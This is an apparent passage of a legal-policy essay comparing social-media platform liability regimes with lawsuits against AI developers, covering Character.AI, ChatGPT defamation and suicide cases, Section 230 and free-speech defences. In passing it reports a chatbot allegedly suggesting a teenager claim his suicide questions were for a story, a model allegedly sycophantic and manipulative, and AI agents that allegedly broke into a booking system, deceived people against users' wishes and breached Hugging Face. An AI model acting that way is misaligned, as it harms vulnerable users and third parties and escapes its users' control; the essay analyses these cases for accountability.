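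Fines have come more slowly. The Commission imposed its first in December 2025, fining Elon Musk's platform X €120 million for a misleading verification badge, an inadequate record of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law because they were addictive. Kaley's lawyers attacked nearly the same features in Los Angeles, but the Commission was asking whether TikTok had assessed and reduced the danger to its users as a whole.

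Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 also relies on risk assessment, but it covers many smaller services. A service must assess the risk that people will use it for illegal purposes and take proportionate steps to reduce that risk. If children are likely to use it, it must also protect them from certain lawful material, such as posts that encourage suicide or eating disorders. The regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes that describe acceptable measures, and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

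Much of the support for the law followed the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who killed herself in 2017. Of the 16,300 posts she had saved, liked or shared on Instagram in her last six months, about 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. In 2022 a coroner found that such material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". The number of posts on Instagram is a weak excuse in a case like hers, because the company's systems were already tracking what she looked at to choose what to show her next.

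Ofcom's early fines fell mostly on small or obscure services. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering requests for information, and in December it fined a pornography company £1 million for inadequate age checks. These cases were easy to prove because the companies had ignored a plain requirement. They are weak evidence of how Ofcom would judge a large platform that had carefully assessed its risks and missed something.

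### Brazil's ruling on notice and systemic failure

Brazil had gone further than most countries in protecting platforms. Under Article 19 of its 2014 internet law, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. In June 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court held by eight votes to three that this rule was partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to people's fundamental rights. Until Congress passes a new law, different rules apply to different kinds of post:

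- For most unlawful posts, a platform can be liable if it fails to act after someone notifies it.
- For alleged defamation, the platform still has to act only on a court order, though it may remove a post sooner.
- For paid advertisements, and for posts that networks of bots spread, the court presumes that the platform is liable even without a notice. The platform can rebut this by proving that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time.
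- For very serious material, such as child sexual abuse, terrorism and encouragement of suicide, a platform is liable for a systemic failure to prevent or remove it. One post that slips through is not enough.

The judges said that none of this amounts to strict liability. The presumption about advertisements comes closest, and it makes sense because a platform that accepts money to promote something has had an opportunity to look at it first. By keeping the court-order requirement for defamation, the judges also answered the concern in Zeran's case that anyone could silence a critic by complaining, but that concern remains for most other kinds of post.

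### Australia's minimum age

Australia chose a restriction that does not depend on proving harm. Since 10 December 2025, certain social media services have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. The services include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, X, YouTube and Reddit. A company that fails to take these steps can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, and there are no penalties for children or parents.

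The government reported in January 2026 that the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The companies could therefore identify many young users once the law required it, which makes it harder for them to claim ignorance of users' ages. But the figure is a count of accounts, and one child may have had several. Some children will also have opened new accounts with a false age. The figure also does not measure whether the children are better off.

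A minimum age avoids the dispute over causation that the Los Angeles jury had to consider, but it also applies to a 15-year-old whom social media helps. A teenager in a remote town may have no other way to meet people with the same illness or sexuality. Reddit and a campaign group, the Digital Freedom Project, challenged Australia's law in the High Court, arguing that it restricts political communication. The law also makes adults prove their age in some cases, and it leaves the design of the apps unchanged for everyone 16 and over. Removing autoplay for all children would have been a narrower rule, but the government would then have had to show which features cause the harm.

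### The duty of care in the US Congress

In July 2024, the US Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3. The bill would require platforms to use reasonable care in designing features such as autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, to prevent or reduce listed harms to children. Those harms include eating disorders, suicidal behaviour and compulsive use. The bill would not require a platform to stop a child from deliberately searching for something. Microsoft and Snap supported it, but the House of Representatives did not vote on it.

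Senators reintroduced the bill in 2025 with the duty of care. In December a House subcommittee approved a version that left the duty out and required platforms to have reasonable policies to address a shorter list of harms. The House version would also override many state laws on the subject. A duty of care could apply to features that nobody has invented yet, but a policy requirement is easier for companies to understand and satisfy.

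Civil liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union oppose the duty because they expect platforms to hide lawful posts as a precaution. For example, a platform can't know whether a frank account of recovering from self-harm will help a depressed teenager or make her worse, so a cautious company would recommend neither that account nor anything like it. The bill's focus on design reduces this danger for autoplay and notifications, but much less for recommendations, where the design of the feature is hard to separate from the choice of posts.

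### Whether a feature can be harmful without the posts

The same argument is the main free-speech objection to the Los Angeles verdict. Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same endless feed and notifications that shows only paint drying. Nobody would become addicted to it, he argues. He concludes that the posts must cause the addiction, so a lawsuit over the features is in effect a lawsuit over speech.

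The example shows that an endless feed needs interesting posts to hold anyone's attention, but the feed may still help to hold it. A casino also needs prizes to attract gamblers, yet a regulator can limit how fast its machines take bets. Similarly, notifications at two in the morning can wake a 12-year-old whatever they are about, and a platform could stop sending them at night without judging any posts. Masnick's objection is stronger for harms that depend on a particular subject, such as distress about one's body after seeing hundreds of edited photographs, because a jury required to ignore the photographs may be unable to do so.

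The companies add that features some people overuse are useful to many others, and that they have introduced private accounts for teenagers, time limits and parental controls. These measures are evidence of care, but how strong that evidence is depends on whether they work and when the company introduced them, which is why plaintiffs want the companies' own research.

### What the companies had seen

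None of these American judgments made a company pay for a post it had no chance of seeing. The parents in the Snapchat case pointed to earlier crashes, and Nylah Anderson's mother pointed to earlier deaths. The claim about the Charleston murders relied on a general tendency of Facebook's algorithm, with little about Roof's own use of it, and failed partly because the judges did not think the murders were a foreseeable result. The Los Angeles jury saw years of internal discussion about children and compulsive use. The New Mexico penalties were largely for false statements to the public.

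But these cases do not all prove that the companies knew of the dangers. The allegations in the Snapchat and TikTok cases only had to be plausible for the cases to continue. A settlement does not prove what a company knew, and the two companies in the Los Angeles case are still appealing. The jurors there were asked about dangers the companies knew or should have known about, so the verdict does not show how much weight they gave to the documents. The law in these cases permits liability for a danger that a company carelessly failed to notice, though the plaintiffs who won before a jury also had evidence that the companies knew.

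The companies produced that evidence by studying their users, and they may study them less in future. In 2025 lawyers for American school districts described a Meta study from 2020 in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely. The lawyers alleged that Meta had stopped the research because it disliked the result, while Meta said the method was flawed. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., refused to let Meta keep certain legal advice secret, after finding that its lawyers had advised researchers to block or alter findings about teenagers in order to limit its liability. Rane and Ramakrishnan fear that AI developers will respond to liability in the same way.

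The Digital Services Act reduces this problem by making the research compulsory and opening some of the data to outsiders. That may be hard to copy in the United States. A 2022 California law required online services to report on how their designs might expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce the risk. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking that requirement, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to give opinions about speech and to act as censors for the state. The judges suggested that a report confined to features such as autoplay, with no opinion about content, might not raise the same problem.

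## Whether the platform precedent applies to AI models

Social media companies mostly pass on what their users write, while an AI model generates its own answers. An AI developer therefore can't easily use one of the best arguments for protecting platforms, that somebody else committed the wrong. Some of the other arguments still apply to developers, and a faulty model is harder to correct than a single bad post.

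| Point of comparison | Social media platform | Model developer | Which way it cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the harmful words or acts | Usually a user | The model, often at a user's request | Against the developer, but less so if the user worked hard to get the answer |
| What the company can monitor | Posts, using software and complaints | Conversations on its own servers, but not copies of the model that customers run themselves | Against a developer that runs the model itself |
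| What it can test beforehand | Its features, but not posts that nobody has written yet | The model's answers and actions, apart from very rare or unimagined failures | Against the developer |
| How quickly it can change the product | It can delete a post in minutes | It can add a filter or withdraw an update in days, but retraining takes longer and can cause new faults | Slightly in the developer's favour |
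| Whose free speech is at stake | The author's, the readers' and the platform's as an editor | The user's, and perhaps the developer's | Mostly against the developer, since no outside author is silenced |
| What records of knowledge exist | Complaints, internal research and staff messages | The same, plus test results and logs of conversations | Either way, depending on what they contain |

The row on testing matters most. In 1995 AOL could not have tested an advertisement that nobody had written yet. An AI developer can run thousands of simulated conversations with a distressed teenager before release, and retrain the model if it answers badly. These tests will still miss very rare failures, but they can catch advice that regularly goes wrong in long conversations.

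A platform can deliver a post without analysing it, whereas a model has to process every word of a message to answer it. Even so, people at the company may not know what the message said. Developers monitor conversations with software that flags dangerous ones, and most flags will be wrong when the danger is rare. Suppose a service handles a billion conversations a day, and 100 of them involve someone planning a shooting. A filter that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand will produce 99 correct flags and about a million false ones. Police could do nothing useful with a million reports a day, but the developer could make the model more cautious in every flagged conversation and have staff read the few thousand that look worst.

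Families filed seven suits in San Francisco over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, alleging that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but had not told the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). If so, OpenAI's monitoring worked, and the number of other conversations it had to monitor is a poor excuse for not reporting the account. AOL was in a similar position once Kenneth Zeran had telephoned to report the posts about him, because it then knew about them.

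Families who sued OpenAI in November 2025 allege that it released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that the model was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative (Fortune, 2025). Such warnings would be much stronger evidence than the vague misgivings OpenAI says its testers had about the April 2025 update, but the families still have to prove that the warnings existed.

### Garcia: a chatbot app as a product

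Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with character chatbots on the app Character.AI, including one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and the app's developer, Character Technologies, alleging that Sewell had become addicted to the app.

Character Technologies argued that product liability does not apply to a service or to ideas, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it, as Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains. Garcia had alleged several design defects, including a failure to confirm users' ages. Conway also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, since Florida law requires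 people who create a foreseeable risk to take reasonable care to reduce it.

The claims therefore depended only on whether the company could have foreseen that children would use an app that barely checked their ages, and that some would become attached to characters built to seem human. The company did not need to be able to predict any particular message.

Conway also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports Garcia's allegations that Google invented and first built the underlying model, and that putting the model into the app made the app defective. The social media cases give little guidance here because Meta builds and runs Instagram itself. Many AI products combine one company's model with another company's app, so a court has to divide responsibility between developer and deployer.

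The court assumed that Garcia's allegations were true and decided only that the case could continue. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed the ruling, as *The Listener's First Amendment* points out. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that October. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that Disney opened the bidding for a licence to the company's technology at $20 million and was hiring much of its staff. People with unpaid claims against a bankrupt company normally have to share what is left with its other creditors, so a later family with an equally good case might recover very little.

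### Walters: warnings and efforts to reduce errors

The journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. The summary falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial.

The warnings helped OpenAI because the person who read them, Riehl, knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things. He had seen repeated notices about mistakes and found within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Cason concluded that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact.

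OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors mattered to the question of fault. OpenAI's expert described them as "industry-leading", and Walters offered no evidence to rebut this or to show what a reasonable publisher would have done instead. He argued that releasing ChatGPT at all was negligent because OpenAI knew it would make things up. Cason replied that such a rule would be strict liability, because OpenAI would be liable for the model's mistakes however careful it was. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes this part of the order at length.

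Cason's reasoning supports the view that general unpredictability does not make a developer negligent. But in the English hepatitis C case, the blood authority's defence failed because it knew in general that some bags carried the virus. The two decisions are compatible because the patients relied on product liability and did not have to prove carelessness.

But Walters had a very weak case. He conceded that he had suffered no actual damages, and Eric Goldman's blog warns that the decision offers only limited lessons. It also notes that a company as dominant as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard that a court will compare it with. *T.J. Hooper*, the case about tugs without radios, allows judges to find a company negligent even if it meets that standard, but only if a plaintiff identifies a precaution the industry has missed.

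Warnings would protect a developer less if its product injured someone. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, imagines a car maker announcing that its brakes sometimes fail for unknown reasons and that drivers should not rely on them. Nobody would think the announcement settled the question of liability. A journalist can check a claim about a lawsuit before publishing it, but a depressed 16-year-old may be unable to check what a chatbot tells him about his own life.

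### Raine: foreseeable danger or misuse

Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in California in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Much of their evidence comes from the company's own systems. They allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide about six times as often as he did. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that they also say OpenAI could have stopped these conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material.

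OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer, it says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). It also argues that he broke its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, according to Storyboard18.

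The argument about circumvention is weak if the method was easy to predict. Product liability law generally requires manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse, and it is very easy to foresee that teenagers will evade a restriction. According to the complaint, ChatGPT itself had suggested that Adam could get the information by saying it was for a story. On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That shows what the company knew in August, but the family needs to prove that it knew, or should have known, by April.

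The 100 referrals help both sides, because they show that a safeguard existed and worked many times, but also that the conversations continued even though the system repeatedly detected signs of danger. The comparison with copyright is less convincing than it looks, because abruptly cutting off a suicidal teenager might cause harm, while blocking a song lyric does not. A jury would have to hear from clinicians about what a careful company would have done.

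OpenAI's argument about causation resembles Meta's in the Los Angeles trial and may be OpenAI's best. It would be harder to use against the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his father, says Mathias had no history of mental health problems.

In February 2026, a San Francisco court grouped Adam's case with eleven others as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By 1 December, the group had grown to 33 cases, with Judge Ethan Schulman presiding (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take the cases outside product liability. News outlets had reported no trial or ruling on the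 merits of the Raine case by early December.

A related federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a judge refused in April to pause it. The argument that a user broke the terms of use is much weaker when the victim, like the mother, was not using the chatbot.

### The Florida State University shooting

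In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan the attack. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed another suit in August 2026 (Cross 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the widow's case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). As of early December, the press had not reported a ruling on the motion.

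The two parts of OpenAI's argument need separate answers. Whether the company could have known depends on what the gunman typed. Suppose one person asks a chatbot when a campus building is busiest, and another asks the same thing after writing that he wants to shoot people there. Nobody could identify the first person as a killer from that question, but the second has revealed his plan to a system the company built to interpret what people write, even if no employee saw it. A court would have to decide whether the company knew or should have known information that only its software had processed.

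The duty to warn has a closer precedent in psychiatry than in social media. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A Florida appeals court refused to adopt that duty in 1991, largely because it doubted that psychiatrists could foresee violence. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot company is less able to foresee violence than a psychiatrist, since it has never met the user and has hundreds of millions of other users.

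Even if OpenAI had no duty to warn the university, it could still have had a duty to design a chatbot that doesn't help with a stated plan to kill. Refusing to answer doesn't require reporting the user to the police or being certain of the user's intentions. The widow's allegation that ChatGPT helped the gunman is therefore more promising than any claim that OpenAI should have warned someone.

The Supreme Court's decision on the Istanbul nightclub attack only partly helps OpenAI. The platforms won because they had treated ISIS like any other user and had no meaningful connection to the attack. A chatbot that answers a gunman's questions about his plan has a much closer connection, and the victims' families don't have to prove that OpenAI consciously participated in a crime to win on negligence.

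### Whether Section 230 covers generated text

Section 230 protects a service only for information that another provider supplied. According to the magazine Reason, a chatbot is itself the provider. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the section, have also said that it does not cover generative AI. The argument for immunity is that a model learned from other people's writing and responds to a user's request, so its answer resembles the extracts a search engine displays, which courts have protected.

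Courts often ask whether a service materially contributed to what made the information unlawful. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit considered a flatmate-finding website that made users state their sex and sexual orientation. The court denied the site immunity for those questions but granted it for what users wrote in an open comments box.

Under the same test, immunity would depend on where the harmful part of a chatbot's answer came from. If a chatbot copies a defamatory sentence from a newspaper's website, the newspaper made the accusation, so there is a fair argument for immunity. If the chatbot summarises an article and leaves out that a court cleared the accused, the model's omission makes the summary harmful. In Walters's case, the model generated the accusation itself, so there was no other provider.

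The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* argues that AI companies have reason not to ask a judge to rule on Section 230, because they would like to keep both it and free speech as possible defences and might lose both. It adds that nobody has materially raised Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text. OpenAI did include it in its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*, but a company can list a defence without asking for an early decision on it.

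Accounts differ on how courts have responded to the Section 230 defence. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, writes that courts have rejected it for chatbots. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* notes that Conway did not address Section 230 in the Garcia ruling, so that ruling is not an example. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) more cautiously says that courts seem increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 when a company asks for dismissal. Blavin represented Character Technologies, so he has little reason to exaggerate the plaintiffs' success.

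### Whether generated text is protected speech

Character Technologies also relied on the First Amendment, comparing Garcia's case to failed lawsuits that blamed songs, films and games for suicides or violence. Conway replied that the company had not explained why words that a model strings together are speech. She therefore wrote in her order, quoted by Courthouse News, that she was "not prepared to hold" that the app's messages are speech under the First Amendment. She left the company free to raise the issue again later, and accepted that it could assert its users' right to receive speech.

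AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech* (2025) calls the ruling unfortunate, and FIRE, a free speech group, argued in a brief that the ruling broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. They have a good point about readers. If a state banned chatbots from criticising its governor, the ban would keep political information from citizens, whoever or whatever wrote it.

The developer's claim that the output is its own speech is weaker. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that handing decisions to AI might weaken the connection between a platform's choices and any human being's right to speak. The more a company insists that it could not predict what its model would write, the harder it is for the company to call the text its own expression. If the text is the company's expression, Section 230 does not protect the company, by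 the reasoning the Third Circuit applied to TikTok's recommendations.

Speech can also create liability. Cason applied ordinary defamation law to ChatGPT's answer, and American courts allow negligence claims over some false statements of fact. The harder cases involve bad advice. In 1988 two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms for a meal, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, but the Ninth Circuit ruled against them in 1991, holding that product liability does not cover the ideas in a book and that a publisher has no duty to check its authors' facts. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI*, uses their lawsuit to argue for caution about AI.

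The same court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments. A chatbot that examines a photograph and tells the user that a particular mushroom is safe seems closer to the chart. Its developer also isn't passing on an independent author's work. However, liability would give the developer a reason to make the chatbot refuse questions about mushrooms, and the same reason applied to the question about medicine put to Ramakrishnan's chatbot.

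Conway's distinction between design and expression may be harder to maintain for chatbots than for social media. A platform can turn off autoplay without considering what any video contains. A chatbot developer can likewise add age checks and session limits without considering what the chatbot says, but a rule against encouraging suicide necessarily restricts its words. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* quotes a court's explanation that *Moody* did not address liability for design features. Plaintiffs whose claims concern a chatbot's answers can't rely on that explanation alone.

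MacCarthy proposes a simpler test, under which a company should be liable for its chatbot's advice whenever a human adviser would be, and should have the same free speech defences. This works well for a chatbot that acts as a therapist, because there are established standards for therapists. It works less well where human liability depends on intent, because a court can't ask what the model meant and would have to ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the conversation.

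Restrictions can also affect the user's rights. In April 2026 a court ordered OpenAI to cut off a mentally ill and dangerous man's access to ChatGPT for three weeks. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) asks whether a court could similarly close someone's email account, and notes that the man could not argue for his freedom of speech because he was not a party to the case.

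### Two lessons from social media

Critics of Section 230 conclude that early immunity let harms grow for decades. Congress passed the law in 1996, but plaintiffs did not begin to win arguments about design until about 2021, and the Los Angeles and New Mexico verdicts came in March 2026. In the meantime, companies built habits, revenues and products around features no court had examined. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks the same gap is opening for chatbots, because no federal law specifically requires their makers to test for harm to children.

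Immunity explains only part of that delay. Endless feeds and autoplay did not exist in 1996, and researchers still disagree about how much harm they do. European law withdrew protection from platforms that knowingly left illegal posts up, yet European teenagers got apps with the same features. Neither legal system required companies to examine their designs until much later. The comparison is imperfect because American companies designed most of these apps under American law, but it suggests that refusing AI developers immunity would not by itself make them look for dangers.

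The opposite lesson is that immunity made a valuable industry possible. Reason credits Section 230 with enabling search engines, social media and countless other services. The law professor Eugene Volokh considers the equivalent argument for AI in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, on The Volokh Conspiracy. A company has to pay to defend even the claims it wins, juries may wrongly decide that a safer design was feasible, and insurers may refuse cover. The richest developers could afford these costs, but new competitors might not be able to. Developers might also stop their models from answering questions about real people, even when the answers would have been accurate.

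Volokh takes these concerns seriously but notes that other industries have raised them too, and that the law has generally let injured people sue anyway. Makers of driverless cars, for example, have no immunity. He finds the question hard for defamation, which harms reputation, but much of that hesitation disappears when a product kills someone.

ChatGPT reached 500 million weekly users by April 2025 without any law that clearly protected it, so the industry did not need immunity to get started. That is limited evidence about whether it needs immunity now, because hardly any developer had lost a judgment by then. If lawsuits contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy, defenders of immunity can cite it as a warning, and critics can reply that a company unable to pay for the deaths it causes should not survive.

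It may also be easier to grant immunity later than to take it away. Congress has made only one substantial exception to Section 230, for sex trafficking, despite years of criticism from both parties. It limited vaccine makers' liability in 1986, soon after lawsuits had begun to drive companies out of the market. One example is weak evidence, and a start-up that fails while Congress deliberates won't come back. But immunity creates large companies that have a strong interest in keeping it. If Congress starts with ordinary liability, it can still limit that liability later if the costs prove too high.

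### The spreadsheet test

Sacks's comparison with Excel is useful because a spreadsheet is a clearer example of a neutral tool than a social media platform is. Suppose a money launderer uses Excel to track his payments. Microsoft did not suggest the crime, does not see the file, and supplied only arithmetic. A developer deserves the same protection if its chatbot formats the same table and is given no hint of what the figures mean.

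The answer to the comparison is different if the tool itself goes wrong. In 2007 a version of Excel displayed the product of 850 and 77.1 as 100,000 instead of 65,535. The fault was plainly in Microsoft's product and nobody would blame the user, though whether Microsoft had to pay for a resulting loss would depend on its licence and on how careful it had been. An invented accusation of embezzlement is the same kind of fault, except that Microsoft could find and correct the mistaken instruction, while OpenAI can only make such inventions less frequent.

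The comparison to a spreadsheet fails when a user reveals a harmful purpose and the tool responds to it. A chatbot adapts its answer to everything the user has told it, while a spreadsheet performs the same calculation whatever the user writes in the next cell. People pay for chatbots because they adapt in this way, and developers can train them to refuse. The Florida State University case depends largely on whether ChatGPT behaved more like a spreadsheet or like an adviser who had heard the user's plan.

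### Agents that nobody asked to do harm

Platform law gives almost no guidance on an agent that does harm no one asked for. In nearly all the social media cases, the injury happened because a person read, watched or posted something. A court could distinguish the wrongdoer, such as the gunman in Istanbul or the anonymous author of the advertisements about Zeran, from the company. In Australia, an agent allegedly removed a stranger from a full fitness class after its user had made an innocent request. Only the businesses that built and supplied the agent could then be held responsible, and perhaps the user for trusting it.

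Section 230 would be a strange defence for a developer whose AI agent broke into a booking system and removed someone from a class, because removing someone is not publishing information that another person provided. The First Amendment would not help much either, because breaking into a system is conduct, even when an agent does it by generating text. The developer also could not easily compare itself to a bookseller who hadn't read his stock. California's AB 316 also prevents the developer from arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

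The Snapchat ruling is the closest platform precedent, since it requires companies to design their own features with reasonable care. But Snap knew what its speed filter did and only had to consider how young drivers would react to it. The developer of an AI agent also has to consider what the agent might do. The older cases about animals and escaping water address that kind of danger more directly than platform law does.

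State attorneys general have nevertheless begun to cite the behaviour of AI agents in lawsuits modelled on those against Meta. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. They also cite agents that commit computer crimes or deceive people against their users' wishes, and rely on OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face breach.

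A claim about misleading statements can succeed without any theory of how agents work, as New Mexico's did against Meta. But such a claim has a limit, because Hugging Face was injured by an internal test, not by anything OpenAI told consumers. Iowa has added a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, which may force a court to consider that conduct directly.
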